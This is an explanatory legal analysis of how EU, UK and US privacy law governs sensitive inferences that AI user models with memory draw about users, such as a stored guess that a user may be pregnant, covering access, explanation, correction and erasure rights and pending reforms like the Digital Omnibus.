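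The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, at first took a narrow view of when an assessment of a person counts as personal data. In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands wanted to see the internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in those notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access lets people check whether data about them are correct, and an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way. If this reasoning had applied to every assessment of a person, data protection law would not have covered most inferences.

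Three years later, the Court took a broader view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an open-book exam and asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and any comments by the examiner were his personal data, and that in principle he had a right of access to both. As the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2017) explains, the comments are an opinion about the candidate's abilities and can affect the candidate. They are the candidate's personal data even though they are also the examiner's.

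The two rulings are consistent if *YS* applies to legal analysis and *Nowak* applies to opinions about a person. "Ana may be pregnant" is an opinion about a person, so it is almost certainly Ana's personal data, even though a language model generated it.

One piece of information can relate to several people, so a proposition about Ana's sister in Ana's profile is the sister's personal data too. If a company holds the profile, the sister has rights against the company, but to use them she would have to suspect that the proposition exists. If Ana runs a GUM on her own laptop for her own use, the sister probably has no such rights, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. Local processing, which protects Ana from companies, may leave her sister with less legal protection.

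California's CCPA defines personal information to include inferences drawn from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes, among other things. In March 2022, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it generated them itself. The rule doesn't cover a firm that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel, because the firm isn't building a profile, but a GUM plainly builds one. Loomba and Leong conclude that the law can regulate what a system infers about a user as strictly as what the user said.

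### Is it sensitive if the traces were not?

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a consumer product, the most relevant exception is explicit consent. A wine order doesn't look like health data, raising the question of whether the prohibition covers health conclusions drawn from it.

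The leading case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The state ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could name the person's partner, and readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that publishing such details counts as processing special category data.

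The law firm Wiggin reports that the Court rejected a narrower reading because it would treat some sensitive data differently from others. That reading relied on the GDPR's wording, which covers data "revealing" some characteristics, such as religion, but data "concerning" others, such as health. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that, in practice, a company therefore needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the special exceptions.

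The guess about Ana is less certain than an inference from a partner's name, and is probably wrong by the system's own estimate, but two later rulings suggest that this doesn't matter much. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to learn it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. Neither ruling sets a minimum probability. Any woman of Ana's age has some chance of being pregnant, so a low enough probability must reveal nothing about her, but 0.4 is probably well above that level.

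The answer may be different in the United Kingdom. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022), a barristers' commentary, points out that the *OT* judgment came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has treated an educated guess as outside the special categories unless an organisation makes it deliberately or uses it to treat someone differently. Although a GUM isn't specifically looking for pregnancies, an assistant that recommends prams to Ana because of a guess that she is pregnant is treating her differently.

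Under the EU's broad reading of sensitive data, a company that passively observes users would be wise to get explicit consent for everything it collects, because almost any bank statement or browser history can reveal something about health or religion. The GDPR also requires consent to be specific and informed. Nobody can list in advance what a GUM might conclude, so it is hard to see how a user could agree to a particular conclusion before the system draws it.

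California protects sensitive information less strictly than the EU does. A business may generally use it, though consumers can tell the business to limit that use. This right applies only if the business processes the information to infer characteristics about the person. The Court of Justice considers that purpose irrelevant.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 fits Ana's case better. It expressly covers health information that a company derives or infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information for anything beyond the service the consumer requested, and consumers can sue. If Ana lived in Seattle, the law would cover the inference "may be pregnant".

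### Can she see it, and how the system reached it?

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT memories of participants who had obtained their data this way. A company answering Ana's request should include the proposition and, on a natural reading, its score, since the 0.4 is also information about her. The reply should also include any details that the product's memory summary leaves out because its designers consider them unsuitable.

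The right to know how a system reached its conclusion is narrower. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles the credit company had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to show them to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

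The operator of a GUM could answer such a request better than the operators of many credit models, because a GUM stores the evidence and written reasoning for each proposition. The operator could also rerun the model without the wine order to see whether the score changes. But the written reasoning is the model's justification for its guess, and the model may have reached that guess in a different way.

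This right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender's automated refusal of credit qualifies, but an assistant's recommendation of alcohol-free restaurants probably doesn't. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a company that sold landlords the label "may be pregnant", if the landlords relied heavily on it.

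Under the California Attorney General's opinion, a business has to disclose an inference but can keep the algorithm behind it secret. The state's new regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to give people notice, let them opt out in many cases and explain the logic on request. Significant decisions are those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Advertising doesn't count, so a stored guess that only changes which adverts Ana gets will not trigger these rules.

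### Can she contest a guess?

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. In *Nowak*, the Court limited this right. The law publisher Mondaq notes that a candidate can't use it to "correct" wrong exam answers. The Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, which for an exam script is to record what the candidate knew at the time. A script would be inaccurate if someone had swapped it with another candidate's, and an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they misrecorded the examiner's opinion.

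By that standard, "may be pregnant, confidence 0.4" could be an accurate record of what the model concluded even if Ana isn't pregnant. European regulators gave a similar example in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. A profile that classes someone as more likely to develop heart disease isn't necessarily inaccurate if that person never develops it. The regulators added that the person may still attach a statement of their own. The score weakens Ana's case that the record is inaccurate, because about 60% of the propositions a calibrated system scores at 0.4 will be false.

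Ana has an advantage over the heart patient, because pregnancy is a present fact that she can check. If she tells the company that she isn't pregnant, it has no good reason to keep the guess. But to correct it, she has to give the company a definite statement about her health in place of a vague guess. If she is pregnant and wants to keep it private, she can't complain that the guess is inaccurate.

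Erasure may be the better remedy. If the guess is health data and Ana never explicitly agreed to its processing, the company is holding it unlawfully and should erase it, whether or not it is true. This doesn't work for a guess such as "Ana is careless with money, confidence 0.6", which is unflattering but belongs to no special category, and which nobody can prove false.

| What Ana wants | Under the GDPR | In California |
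|---|---|---|
| To correct the guess | Correction if it is inaccurate, or a statement of her own beside it | Correction if it is inaccurate, though the business may weigh all the circumstances or delete it instead |
| To freeze it during a dispute | The company must restrict its use while it checks a claim of inaccuracy | No matching general right |
| To delete it | Erasure if the processing is unlawful, the data are no longer needed, or she withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies | A right that covers information collected from her, so it may miss a conclusion the business drew |
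| To stop further use | Objection if the company relies on its legitimate interests, and always for direct marketing | Limits on the use of sensitive information, and an opt-out from its sale |

Ana could also argue that the score is badly calibrated and therefore inaccurate. She can't show this from a single claim, but a regulator could demand the company's test results, if the company has tested its system.

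An older American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, puts the burden on the company. A credit bureau has to delete or change disputed information that it finds to be inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. A guess like the one about Ana would have little chance of surviving a dispute. But the Act covers agencies, such as Experian, that supply reports for decisions about credit, jobs or insurance. It would not normally cover an assistant's private notes about its user.

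### The right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue that Europe needs a new right to fill this gap. They start from the claim that the harm of modern data analysis often comes from the conclusions drawn about a person, even though the data behind them may be trivial, like a wine order, and may have been shared willingly.

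Their second premise is that data protection law, as the Court interprets it, mostly governs the data that go into an assessment. People can check those data and have them corrected, but under *YS* and *Nowak*, other areas of law govern the quality of the assessment itself. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct, delete and object to them are all weaker in practice.

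The third premise is that other remedies don't make up for this. The rules on automated decisions don't cover conclusions that a human reviews or that have only minor effects. Companies can claim trade secrecy. Many conclusions are opinions or predictions, so the person can't disprove them.

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a duty to justify "high-risk inferences". These are conclusions that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable conclusion.

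Whether Ana is pregnant is plausibly relevant to her budgeting assistant, since a baby costs money. Reliability would be harder to show, because the company would need evidence of how often people with her pattern of payments and page visits are pregnant. The operator of a GUM also couldn't justify every conclusion beforehand, because nobody knows what the system will conclude. The operator would have to block whole subjects such as health or ask users about each sensitive proposition before storing it.

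The second premise still holds, but in a reduced form. The *OT*, *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke* rulings strengthened the protection of sensitive inferences, and *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* widened the duty to explain automated assessments. These rulings may let Ana have a guess about pregnancy erased or get an explanation for a refused loan, but none of them lets her challenge a conclusion on the grounds that the evidence for it is poor.

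A regulator could build much of the proposed right from existing GDPR provisions. The GDPR requires processing to be fair and limited to what is necessary, and under its preamble, companies that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures. But the preamble doesn't bind companies by itself, and Ana would depend on a regulator to take up her complaint. German credit law offers a precedent for a firmer rule. Since April 2010, it has allowed certain uses of a score only if a scientifically recognised method shows that the underlying data matter for the prediction.

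In the United States, the proposal would also raise First Amendment problems. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the creation and sharing of information as speech, so a company could argue that a law against unreasonable conclusions restricts what it may say or think about its customers. It is uncertain how well that argument would apply to a profile that the company shares with no one.

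The hardest problem for the proposal is that a well-founded inference can do as much harm as a careless one. A model that inferred Ana's pregnancy with 95% accuracy would easily pass the reliability test, so her protection would depend on the first two questions, about acceptable data and relevance. Those questions require value judgements, and companies, regulators and users will often disagree about them.

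### The Digital Omnibus

These European rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed amendments to the GDPR and several other laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should settle its position in February. Negotiations between the institutions start only after that, so the current GDPR still applies.

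The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. This would make little difference to a company that keeps Ana's profile under her account, but it could matter for a recipient who gets the profile without her name. The EU's data protection authorities objected. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council has kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes.

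The Commission also proposed to rewrite the article on automated decisions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. The Council's first draft removed that change, and the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right but adds that a company may automate a decision that a human could also have taken.

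The same May draft would let AI developers process sensitive data that end up in their systems incidentally, provided they have tried to keep such data out and erase any they find. This exemption does not cover sensitive data that users enter through prompts. Screenshots and bank feeds are not obviously prompts, so a company might argue that the exemption covers passive observation. That argument would be hard to make for a stored proposition like Ana's, because a system that has recorded "may be pregnant" has already identified the sensitive information and kept it. The October text replaced this draft and may be worded differently.

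The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who use the right for purposes other than protecting their data, while the May draft focuses on requests made with a provable intention to abuse the right. According to a European Trade Union Institute study, described in a 17 November item on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

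The most disputed part is the legal basis for AI. Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), argues that the Council's text would automatically treat the use of personal data for AI as a company's overriding legitimate interest, so companies wouldn't need consent. noyb is a campaign group and describes the text in very harsh terms. The May draft still made an exception where the person's own interests outweigh the company's, and Rudl reports that people would keep their right to object. Even if noyb is right, a company couldn't rely on legitimate interest alone to guess whether someone is pregnant, because health data also need one of the special exceptions.

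The European Parliament may take the opposite position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a June draft by two of its committees largely preserves people's data rights and their protections against automated decisions.

### Bank data in the United States

Much of the evidence about Ana comes from her card payments. A 2010 law lets Americans request their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on sharing that data with apps. Under the rule, an app could collect, use and keep the data only as reasonably necessary for the service the consumer requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data would not count as part of that service.

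Banks sued the day the bureau published the rule, and in 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, decided to reconsider it. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until that review is finished. While the order stands, the limit on secondary use has no practical force, and users depend on state law and companies' own promises. The rule was also written around the bank's data, so even if it were enforced, it would be less clear whether an app could keep a conclusion such as "may be pregnant" after deleting the payments behind it.

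### Assistants with memory

Regulators have only begun to deal with assistants that remember. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO listed the unintended inference of special category data as a risk, along with the concentration of personal information in personal assistants. The report looks ahead at possible problems and isn't binding. Loomba and Leong think existing duties of access, correction and deletion can apply to saved memories because a company can search them.

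European law may also affect when products become available in Europe. Constantin reported that OpenAI launched Computer History without the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Pro users there got it a week later. In April 2025, when OpenAI held back an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory in the same places, it said it needed additional outside reviews to comply with local rules. The upgrade arrived there the following month, switched off by default. Computer History may have been delayed for similar reasons, but a one-week delay could also be an ordinary staged release.
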